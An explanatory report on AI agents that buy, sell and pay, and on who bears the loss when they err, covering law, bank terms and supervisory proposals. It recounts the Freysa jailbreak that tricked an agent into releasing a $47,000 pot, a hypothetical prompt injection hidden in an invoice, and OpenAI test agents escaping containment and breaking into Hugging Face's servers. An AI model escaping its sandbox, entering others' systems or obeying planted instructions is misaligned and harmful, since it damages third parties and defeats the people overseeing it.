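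Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging anything. In two of these runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller did, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

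People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to its prices.

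The participants were volunteers from one company, trading unwanted belongings with colleagues, so the price gaps may not carry over to ordinary shops. The ratings are more worrying, because they suggest that a firm whose agent was worse than a toner shop's might pay a fifth more for every cartridge and still think each deal fair. The firm would never see the price a better agent could have got. Reading its agent's log wouldn't help much, so it would have to compare what it paid with prices elsewhere.

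### The agent with $4.75

On 2 September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which reproduces two emails purportedly from AI agents and adds almost no comment.

The sender of the first, signed "Tenner", claimed to be a Claude model with full control of a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and a limited budget for running the model. It had 24 hours to raise the wallet's balance to $10. It was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents, get around identity checks, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

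According to the email, no identity check had stopped the agent in twenty hours, because other obstacles came first. CAPTCHAs kept it off several social networks. GitHub turned it away because its internet address belonged to a data centre, and one forum deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old. Payment services and freelance sites took days to release money. A task market for agents accepted a cryptographic key that the agent had created seconds earlier. But the only task quick enough to help required a $13.27 stake, which the wallet couldn't cover, for a chance at $10.50, so even a winner would have lost money.

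Another complaint in the email is that websites treat an agent that identifies itself the same as one that hides. According to the second email, eight of 257 communities on the network Lemmy that require newcomers to complete an application form had put instructions in it to trap AI applicants. One community told any bot to ignore everything else and answer 24 + 24, so that a reply of "48" would reveal it.

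Schneier confirms in his post that he received the emails, but the post contains no independent evidence of the server, the wallet, the deadline or the failed sign-ups. It is also unclear from the first email whether the wallet reached $10. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. Their style is weak evidence that an agent sent them, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write an email.

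The first email links to a public ledger of the attempt. Anyone could confirm the wallet's payments on a blockchain, but not whether a model or its operator chose them. Some of the technical claims are easier to check: the email standard does allow a server to receive mail without the usual mail record, as the sender says it did. The story is therefore much more useful as a list of obstacles that others can test than as evidence that an agent tried to earn its own living.

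### Losses from wallets, and a human behind the agent

Two earlier cases involved larger sums. Both happened on older systems, so they are better evidence of how a wallet can lose money than of how today's models would behave.

In November 2024 an agent called Freysa held a prize pot in cryptocurrency, with instructions never to release it. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money, and most of each fee went into the pot. After 481 failed attempts, one player told Freysa that its function for approving transfers was meant for receiving money, and then offered a $100 contribution. Freysa called the function and sent the player the whole pot, about $47,000. This was a game with willing players, so the winner stole nothing, but the agent's instructions were the only thing protecting the money.

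AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X, lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, in March 2025. Its maintainer said that an intruder had got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two replies that made it send the money. By that account, the theft did not depend on manipulating the model. The maintainer then moved the system to new servers, replaced its keys and suspended access to the dashboard.

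A supposed agent can also turn out to be a person. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website, and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that effectively none of the purchases were automated, and that contractors in the Philippines filled in the checkout pages by hand. A completed order is poor evidence that software placed it, because a contractor's order and an agent's would look much the same to a shop.

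### Which controls would have helped

The cases have four main causes, and a control that deals with one may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Cases | What would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement | Cubes sold below cost, eggs without a stove, accepting the first offer | Required price checks and quotes; a person who knows the business reviewing unusual orders | A sensible-looking order that is wrong |
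| Deception by outsiders | Ash's leaked emails, the newsroom giveaway, Freysa | Software outside the model that checks who is asking and limits what the agent can send or give away | A fraudster who deceives an authorised person |
| Stolen access | AIXBT | Strong sign-in for the control panel; a separate approval for large transfers; fast revocation | Small thefts below the approval threshold |
| Human fraud | Nate, as alleged | Independent tests and access to the system's own logs | Staged demonstrations and forged records |

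Some cases have more than one cause. The impostor deceived Ash with a display name, but Ash also showed poor judgement, because it had already spotted the same trick in another chat. Ordinary software that always checked the user ID would have stopped the trick in both chats without relying on the model's memory.

Spending limits reduce the loss from the first three causes but do not remove the causes themselves. A low cumulative limit would have cut AIXBT's loss, but no spending limit would have helped Jarvis's owner, whose bank details went out in an email. Spending limits also do not stop an agent from breaking into other computers to complete its task, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

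Human approval guards against more causes of failure, but the approver has to know something the agent doesn't. The employee who knew about the onion law stopped a bad contract that two agents had approved. Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same information, approved most of the requests it received.

Better models should make fewer bad purchases and may be harder to deceive. But they won't prevent a theft like the one from AIXBT, because an intruder who controls the system that gives the agent its orders doesn't need to fool the model. A more obedient agent might carry out the thief's instructions more reliably.

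## Who bears the loss when an agent errs

Whichever control fails, someone other than the agent has to pay for what it bought, because US law does not treat the agent as a legal person. The purchasing agent doesn't own the $500 in its wallet, and the toner shop can't sue it. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, explains that a court therefore has to attribute everything an agent does to a person or a company, even if neither the user nor the developer expected the action.

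In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that a chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

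### How software makes a contract

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human looked at what they did or at the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. If the purchasing agent orders toner from the shop's automated checkout, the firm can't refuse to pay just because no human saw the order.

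The shop still has to show that the order was the firm's. Section 9 of UETA lets it use any evidence, including how well the security procedure works. A valid signature from the agent's key is good evidence, but the firm can rebut it by showing that a thief had the key. UETA's official comments treat a program as a tool and hold the user responsible for the results. They also say that programs may come to act autonomously through artificial intelligence, and leave it to the courts to adapt to this.

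The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, has a similar starting rule: unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. Unlike UETA, it also prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A toner shop might be unable to enforce an order for 4,000 cartridges from a firm of five people, but an order for $400 of toner would not look odd. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

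UETA's rule on errors protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a page with no confirmation step. A firm whose own program made the error has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. In the United States, it can usually escape the contract only if the other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

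When programs trade with each other, it is hard to say who "knew" anything. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in 2020, after a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price because of a fault at the exchange. The court asked what the programmer knew when writing the program, since the program could only carry out decisions already built into it. That test would help little with an agent based on a language model, because nobody decides its purchases in advance.

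### Why agency law fits badly

The law of agency governs human representatives such as buyers and brokers. A buyer can commit their firm to an order with a shop if the firm authorised them to place it, or if the firm's conduct led the shop to reasonably believe that it had. A buyer who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the shop personally. Buyers also owe their firm duties of care and loyalty, so the firm can sue a buyer who takes bribes from suppliers.

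An AI agent can't pay compensation or owe anyone a duty, so claims against the agent itself disappear. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, a firm is responsible for its faulty agent much as it would be for a faulty fax machine, even if no one expected the fault.

Courts may still borrow from agency law when the shop could see the agent's limits. If the firm's signed mandate allowed orders of up to $500 and the shop accepted one for $700, the firm has a good argument that the order does not bind it. A limit that exists only in the firm's instructions to the agent helps the firm much less, because the shop could not have known about it.

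### One $400 purchase in four versions

Suppose the firm finds a $400 charge for toner that it doesn't want. It could have come about in four ways:

- A thief copied the agent's private key and ordered toner for delivery to a rented mailbox.
- The agent read hidden text in an invoice and ordered the toner itself, for delivery to the same mailbox.
- The office manager asked for "four black", meaning cartridges at $25 each, and the agent ordered four boxes at $100 each.
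- The agent bought the right cartridges at a good price, for a printer that the firm was about to replace, and had too little left for the packaging the firm needed that week.

| What went wrong | Who might pay | What the firm would have to prove | What the others would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The thief, the shop, the card issuer, the IT contractor or the firm | Someone without authority placed the order. Against the contractor: careless storage exposed the key | The shop: the order was the firm's own act |
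| Prompt injection | The thief, the provider, the contractor or the firm | The hidden text caused the order. Against the provider or contractor: it broke a promise or neglected reasonable precautions | The shop: the firm's agent placed the order |
| Misread instruction | The firm, the provider or the shop | The instruction was clear. Against the provider: the product fell short of what the contract promised. Against the shop: it had reason to know of the mistake | The provider: the instruction was ambiguous, or its terms exclude the loss |
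| Defeated purpose | The firm, or in rare cases the provider | The provider promised this kind of judgement, or steered the purchase for its own benefit | The shop: it delivered what the agent ordered |

The prompt injection is the hardest to classify. The firm would compare it to the stolen key, because a stranger caused the order. The shop would compare it to a fraudster deceiving an employee, and an employee with authority to buy toner generally commits the firm even when deceived. The shop's comparison seems closer, since the agent had authority and nothing about the order looked wrong. But if the shop had planted the text, the firm could cancel the contract for fraud.

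A claim against the provider is difficult in every version. Software contracts usually limit damages, often to the fees the customer has paid. Many US states also don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the firm would have to rely on the contract. Even with a strong case, the firm would need to explain to a court why a language model ordered boxes instead of cartridges, and an expert witness would cost far more than $400.

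### How the payment method changes the answer

The firm may not need to win any of these arguments if its payment method gives it a refund.

| | US credit card | US Regulation E | EU payment law | Stablecoin transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Consumers, and businesses in part | Consumers with bank or prepaid accounts | Consumers and businesses, though contracts can reduce a business's protection | Nobody specifically |
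| Payment without permission | The cardholder owes at most $50, and often nothing under card network rules | The customer owes up to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days, up to $500 if they report later, and possibly more after 60 days | The bank generally refunds by the end of the next business day; the customer may owe €50, or everything after gross negligence | The owner has to find and sue the thief |
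| Wrong or missing goods | The cardholder can dispute the charge | Generally no refund | Generally no refund, but consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days under a separate law | The buyer has to ask the seller |

If the firm paid by card, it has the best chance of recovering its money in the version where a thief stole the key. A card helps little with the four boxes of toner, because the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. Paying with a stablecoin leaves the firm worse off in all four versions, since it has to recover the money from whoever received it. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed applying Regulation E to some stablecoin payments, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

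Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, doesn't cover the firm's business account. It would cover the manager's household money if she used an agent for that, and the bank would have to prove that she had authorised a disputed transfer. But if a customer gives somebody her password and that person exceeds her instructions, she is liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting transfers from them. The official commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples.

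The regulation defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, so it is unclear how the exception applies to a program. A bank could argue that the manager gave her password to the agent's provider, which is an organisation, or that the agent was her own tool. Under either argument, she would probably bear the loss if the agent misread an instruction. She has a better case after a prompt injection, because the thief is a person and she never gave the thief her password. The CFPB advised in 2021 that a transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it, but it did not address cases where the fraudster tricks the customer's agent.

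Under existing EU law, an agent's provider could be licensed as a payment initiation company, which may start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and then claims the money from the company if the company was responsible, so the customer doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. A customer who gives a password to an unlicensed agent is in a weaker position, because the bank may call that gross negligence.

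### The clauses from Wells Fargo and Chase

US banks have tried to settle by contract who bears the loss. Wells Fargo told customers that from 24 November 2026 requests from an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to National Law Review, the clause itself goes further, deeming every transaction that an agent starts to be authorised and disclaiming any duty to monitor what agents do.

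Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that the customer also pays when the agent exceeds its mandate. To end that responsibility, the customer has to withdraw the agent's permission, notify the bank, and keep proof of the withdrawal to show if the bank asks. A spokesperson for the bank said that customers can grant and withdraw permissions outside its systems, so it can't always see when they do. That is a fair reason to require notice. But Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, wonders what happens if the customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on. A customer in that position should change the password as well as call the bank.

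JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website make users responsible for an agent's "incorrect interpretation or implementation of your instructions", for its unintended actions, and for anything it does beyond the authority they gave it. The bank's Digital Services Agreement says that a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. National Law Review dates that agreement to 1 January 2027, but More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* says it took effect on 27 October 2026, and Realtid gives the same date for the change. A customer whose payment goes wrong between those dates would need to check which version applied to their account.

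Citi's new terms leave the customer with the loss even if someone hacks the agent, as TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports. The terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, which gives customers another reason to choose the bank's agent over an independent one.

These clauses extend an older practice. Wells Fargo's agreement from May 2026 already treated a human delegate's transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". Some older bank contracts collected by Law Insider treat any outside service that has the customer's password as the customer's agent. But a customer may be able to limit a human delegate's access, and can sue a delegate who steals. A customer who gives an AI agent a password cannot set such limits and has to claim against the provider.

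**What consumer law allows.** The statute behind Regulation E forbids contracts that waive a consumer's rights under it, so a clause in a bank's terms can't turn a thief's transfer into an authorised one. Such a clause adds little when the customer gave the agent a password and Regulation E's exception applies, because the customer was already liable, and it can't make the customer liable when the exception doesn't apply. The clauses may therefore have their main effect by discouraging customers from claiming refunds they are entitled to. Chase's website terms partly acknowledge this limit by preserving the bank's duties under applicable law, as did Wells Fargo's older terms on delegates, which made an exception for anything the law prohibits.

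Requiring proof of revocation could also go too far. Under Regulation E, a customer who gave someone a password stops being responsible for that person once they notify the bank. A bank that received the notice would struggle to justify refusing a refund because the customer had lost a screenshot. National Law Review adds that US law on unfair and deceptive practices applies to these clauses. It advises banks to show them in plain language just before a customer connects an agent, and to make sure staff can act on a revocation.

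The small firm has less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business transfers, the bank bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. If it did, the firm bears the loss unless it can show that the thief didn't get in through its own people or systems. The firm couldn't show this if the thief copied a key from its server. The bank and the firm can't change most of these rules by contract. The rules give little guidance on cases where an agent had permission to pay but paid for the wrong thing.

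### Ways to allocate the loss

If the principal always pays, the rule is easy to apply and the firm has a reason to set low limits and write clear instructions. But the provider has little reason, other than the fear of losing customers, to fix a model that confuses boxes with cartridges. If the provider pays instead, it has a stronger reason to fix such mistakes, which it can see across thousands of firms and correct for all of them at once. However, a firm that bears none of the loss may stop checking its agent's orders. Some firms might even claim that the agent misread their instructions whenever they regretted a purchase.

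A third approach assigns the loss to the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". If a share *p* of orders goes wrong, each bad order costs *L*, and a precaution that costs *c* per order prevents a share *e* of the bad ones, the precaution is worth

*B* = *e* × *p* × *L* − *c*

for each order. Suppose one order in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $400, so the average loss is $0.40 an order. The figures in this table are invented.

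| Precaution | Share of errors prevented | Cost per order | Net benefit per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager reads every order | 90% | $1.00 | −$0.64 |
| The shop sends a confirmation message | 50% | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| The provider adds a checking step | 80% | $0.10 | $0.22 |

Here the provider should pay, and having the manager read every order costs more than the mistakes do. But if the orders were for $40,000, the manager's check would be worth $35 an order, more than either alternative. Which party can avoid the loss most cheaply depends on the size and type of the purchase. A court would spend more than the price of the toner if it worked this out for each $400 dispute, so the approach needs fixed categories that everyone knows beforehand.

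Strict liability makes a party pay without proof of carelessness, so the firm would not have to explain the model's reasoning. Manufacturers already face it for defective products. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It compensates for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as an unwanted purchase. US product liability law generally excludes such losses too.

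Lawmakers could also make providers or operators carry insurance. The EU already requires this of payment initiation companies, so it can work where a licensing authority can check the policy. It would suit providers better than small firms. With an expected loss of $0.40 an order, a firm that places 100 orders a year has an expected annual loss of $40, which might not cover an insurer's paperwork. A provider could insure all its customers together, but then one faulty model update might cause thousands of claims on the same day, and insurers prefer risks that don't all materialise at once.

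A bond is money that the provider or operator deposits before anything goes wrong. If an agent's payment to a toner shop bounced, the shop could claim against the bond without first having to find the firm operating the agent. If that firm posts the bond, it isn't protected from its own agent, because any compensation would come from its own money. Somebody still has to decide whether a claim is valid.

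### Chip cards as a precedent

Wagman points to how the card industry divided losses when it introduced chips. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a US card usually bore the loss when a criminal copied the card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. Under the new rule, the shop bore the loss if the card had a chip that its terminal couldn't read. If both the bank and the shop had upgraded, the bank still bore the loss. This gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals, and Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

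A similar rule could work for stolen keys and reused mandates. A toner shop could bear the loss if it shipped goods without checking a signed mandate, and the firm could bear it if it never gave its agent one. Both facts are easy to check afterwards, as a card network can see whether a terminal read a chip.

The comparison does not hold for misread instructions, because no device certifies that an agent has good judgement, and so neither party can be blamed for failing to install one. A log can show that the manager wrote "four black", but not whether a competent agent should have asked what she meant. The chip rule also divided losses between banks and shops that had contracts with the same networks, and did not apply to cardholders. Not all providers have such contracts, and an ordinary stablecoin transfer involves no card network that could impose the rule. After the shift to chips, much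 card fraud moved to online purchases, where nobody inserts a chip. Criminals who can no longer steal an agent's key may likewise put more effort into deceiving the agent.

### Wagman's case for intent and loyalty

Besides a rule about losses, Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, wants two changes that would reduce purchases like the cartridges for the old printer. One is the fuller mandate, with the user's priorities and conditions, which the shop, the payment company and any later arbiter could check. The other is a duty of loyalty, because a provider that earns money from merchants has a conflict of interest. She proposes enforceable standards, like those for brokers and financial advisers, on whose interests an agent serves and how it discloses paid influence. She also wants independent checks that agents follow their mandates.

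A more detailed mandate could hurt the user in a dispute. If the manager lists eleven conditions and forgets to mention the new printer, the provider can argue that she accepted the risk by leaving it out. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor whom Realtid quotes from *Wired*, says consumers approve goals, not every click. People use an agent partly to avoid writing such lists. A short list of actions that need the user's approval is probably more realistic than a full statement of intent.

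Wagman also says that no rule currently decides who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending limit but doesn't do what it was meant to do. Hoppe's account suggests that there is a default, because a court would attribute the purchase to somebody, and in a sale that will usually be the firm that used the agent. The banks' clauses suggest the same default. Wagman's complaint makes more sense as an objection to this default than as a claim that none exists.

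She doubts that private standards will allocate liability well, since every company involved in setting them would like someone else to bear the loss. Yet the chip rule she admires was a private standard. The card networks could impose it because banks and shops couldn't do without them. If a few companies come to control most agents' payments, they might be able to write a similar rule, though they would have a strong incentive to exempt themselves.

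These objections are weaker against the duty of loyalty. The provider, a legal person, would owe this duty, so the firm would regain the claim it has against a disloyal human buyer. The duty would also be easier to enforce than a duty of good judgement, because the firm would have to show only that the toner company had secretly paid the provider to favour it, not that the agent should have bought packaging instead of toner.

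### California's suit and Arizona's investigation

Two state actions concern what developers owe to people who never hired their agents. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. The company believes the agents were looking for solutions to the test. It found they had opened five customer datasets, and reported no effect on other models or datasets that its customers use.

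California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 incidents. The 80 cases were not necessarily successful attacks. The complaint also says that an agent escaped again on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours.

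The central dispute is about foresight. OpenAI wrote in August that agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Both statements could be true, since a company can foresee that an agent may escape even if nobody tells it to.

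OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the company's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other laboratories' problems don't disprove the claim that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate, though they could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard.

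IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that no court has ruled on either claim. The state wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, the profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court found the two named defendants each liable for 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The order and the profits matter much more, although a court could count violations differently and reach a far larger total.

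A ruling for California could establish that a developer must contain agents during testing even when no employee chose their target. It would be less helpful in deciding who pays for the unwanted toner. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas the purchasing agent's provider supplies a model that the firm and its contractor deploy. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for its own tests without deciding how providers and customers should share the loss from an ordinary mistake. If the parties settle, the developer's duty during testing may also remain undecided.

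Arizona's case is at an earlier stage. On 18 November its attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that she would not name the other companies or the Arizona banks her office had contacted. OpenAI did not immediately comment. Infobae points out that no public information so far describes what the agents did inside the banks or identifies an affected customer.

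Prosecutors would first have to separate agents that broke in from agents whose users had given them a password. Password sharing appears to explain many of the cases banks have reported. For most serious crimes, prosecutors would also have to prove what people at the company knew or intended, because the law does not recognise a guilty mind in an agent. A prosecution could test how much a developer must know about its agents' behaviour before it commits a crime by continuing to offer them. Mayes is investigating but has not announced charges against anyone. California's suit is a civil case, so it cannot convict OpenAI of a crime.

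## What financial supervisors ask of firms that use agents

Financial supervisors try to prevent the harm from agents that prosecutors and courts deal with afterwards. They do this mainly by making banks find out who their customers are and watch what they do with their money. When the small firm opens a bank account, the bank identifies the firm and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In the United States, that generally means anyone with at least 25% of the shares, plus one person who runs the business. The bank checks their names against sanctions lists, which name people and companies that others may not deal with. It then monitors the firm's payments and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

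### Where customer checks fail

These checks still work if the purchasing agent pays from the firm's bank account, but they work much less well if it pays from a stablecoin wallet it created itself. A program can generate a private key in a fraction of a second without asking anyone, so nobody identifies the customer. A wallet has no shareholder register that would show its beneficial owner. Sanctions lists include some blockchain addresses, but they can't include an address that a program has just created.

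Monitoring can miss illicit money when it is spread over many wallets. Suppose a criminal wants to hide $90,000. A bank would probably notice that sum passing through one new account. If software spreads it over 1,000 wallets, each handles only $90 and none looks suspicious. Criminals have long split money this way, but they had to recruit people to make the deposits.

Banks' fraud systems also look for departures from human habits, which are a poor guide to how software behaves (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*). A payment for toner at three in the morning might be suspicious if the office manager made it but normal if her agent did.

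Investigators can still group wallets by who first funded them, because blockchain payments are public, though this can wrongly link strangers. Most criminals also eventually want to turn stablecoins into ordinary money, and the exchanges that do this generally have to identify their customers. But an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on data and computing might never need an exchange.

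Banks, exchanges and other financial companies must check their customers for money laundering, but a toner shop and its customers normally don't have to. Sanctions apply far more widely. The US Treasury can fine a company for paying a sanctioned party even if the company didn't know, and US sanctions also cover businesses at least half owned by sanctioned people. If the purchasing agent buys cartridges from a cheap supplier with such an owner, the firm could be breaking the law.

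### Know Your Agent as a set of questions

Know Your Agent is a proposal to extend customer checks to software that acts for a customer. A bank would check which agent it is dealing with, whose it is, what authority it has and whether that authority is still valid. Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, also wants banks to know where an agent comes from and how reliable it is, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*.

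| Question | Tools that help answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | A key with a certificate, such as SPIFFE provides | Whether the model behind the key has changed |
| Whose? | The bank's customer check, linked to the agent's key | Who is really behind a front company |
| With what authority? | A delegated token or a signed mandate | Whether the purchase makes sense |
| Still valid? | An expiry time and a live check for revocation | Changes since the last check |
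| How reliable? | Independent tests and a record of past transactions | How the agent will behave in a new situation |

For the first question, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to signatures of the agent's current code and model. Software would recheck this identity at every critical operation, which could reveal a change of model. If the firm rents the model, detecting a change would require the provider's help.

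Some payment systems can already record an agent's authority. Under UPI Autopay in India, PayTo in Australia and Pix Automático in Brazil, a customer can authorise charges by amount, frequency and recipient, and cancel the permission in a banking app. Citi's *Agentic Commerce* therefore argues that much of Know Your Agent already exists. Such a permission would suit a monthly software subscription better than the toner purchase, where the customer would have to name the recipient before the agent had compared shops.

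Incode, which sells identity checks, objects in *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* that the current standards verify the agent and its mandate but not the human behind them. This is true of most of the tools, but Davidovic and Tourpe want regulators to consider requiring agents' identities to link to legal entities. A bank would then still have to find out who owns the entity, so Know Your Agent can't replace the older customer checks.

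The record of an agent's reliability is the weakest part. Davidovic and Tourpe list ERC-8004, the blockchain register of agents, among the tools for identity and reputation, but its ratings are easy to fake, so a bank could not rely on them.

### Which documents bind anyone

Most of what officials published about agents in 2026 creates no duties for the firm or its bank. In a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, Davidovic and Tourpe give their own views and say they aren't prescribing policy. They divide a payment into three layers: an agent works out what to buy, fixed rules determine whether the payment may proceed, and the payment system carries it out. They would confine language models mainly to the first layer because a model can give different answers to the same request.

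Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave the speech *Agents of change* at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June (Breeden, 2026). She asks how customers can securely consent to a series of purchases, who should bear the loss from a wrong one, and how to stop AI companies and payment systems from building "walled gardens". She doubts that a human can realistically approve everything agents do. The speech changes no rules, but the Bank is also leading the design of the UK's next retail payment system and wants it to support agents, which could affect the purchasing agent more than the speech does.

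HM Treasury has published a Financial Services AI Adoption Plan, which does not by itself bind banks. According to Breeden, the Treasury also intends to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents.

Singapore has three documents with different legal weight. Its general framework for agentic AI offers guidance to organisations in any industry. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, it advises them to choose suitable tasks, limit the agent's autonomy and access, decide where a human must approve, maintain technical controls and educate users. The small firm could start by letting its agent buy toner and giving it no access to payroll.

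The second document, MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), is for financial institutions. It proposed that boards oversee AI risks and that banks keep an inventory of the AI they use, with stricter controls where more is at stake. MAS was still finalising the guidelines on 5 August 2026, when it confirmed that they cover agents, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Ignoring MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS can count it against a bank when judging how well the bank manages risk.

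The third, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), is a white paper that MAS published with banks and technology companies on 3 July. It describes agents' payments in much more detail than the guidelines but has less force. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will require.

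| Text | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Money-laundering and sanctions laws | Binding on those they cover, whether a person or an agent starts the payment |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties that depend on how a company uses AI |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory expectations once final |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance |
| SAFR | Industry proposal |
| HM Treasury's plan, the IMF note and Breeden's speech | None by themselves |

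IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* finds that no jurisdiction has a complete rulebook for autonomous agents, so supervisors apply their existing rules on governance, conduct and resilience. The EU AI Act's heavier duties apply to listed uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not to buying office supplies such as toner. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for using AI, which would not be binding.

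### A check before every payment

SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Fintech News Singapore reports that it is meant for agents that take actions, such as initiating payments or submitting trading orders, and not for those that only make recommendations. The small firm's bank could use such a checkpoint for the purchasing agent.

1. **Request.** The agent proposes to pay shop B $180 for six cartridges. No money has moved yet.
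2. **Policy check.** The checkpoint confirms that the agent is registered and authorised to pay. It then collects the rules for this payment, such as the firm's list of approved shops, its $500 monthly limit and the bank's sanctions screening, and compares the request with them.
3. **Decision.** The checkpoint allows the payment, allows it but flags it for review, holds it for a person, or refuses it.
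4. **Log.** The checkpoint records the decision, including any refusal.

PYMNTS describes the four possible decisions. With rules invented for the small firm, they might work like this:

| Proposed payment | Decision |
|---|---|
| $30 to a shop the agent has used thirty times | Allow |
| $180 to the same shop, six times the usual amount | Allow and flag for review |
| $250 to a shop the agent has never used | Hold for the office manager |
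| $30 to a company on a sanctions list | Refuse |

If the bank had checked the agent only when the firm opened its account in March, it would miss later changes. By October the manager might have cut the monthly limit to $300, and shop B might have a sanctioned owner. A check before each payment can catch both changes if somebody has updated the records it uses. Banks already screen many payments against sanctions lists, so the main new step is comparing each payment with the agent's mandate.

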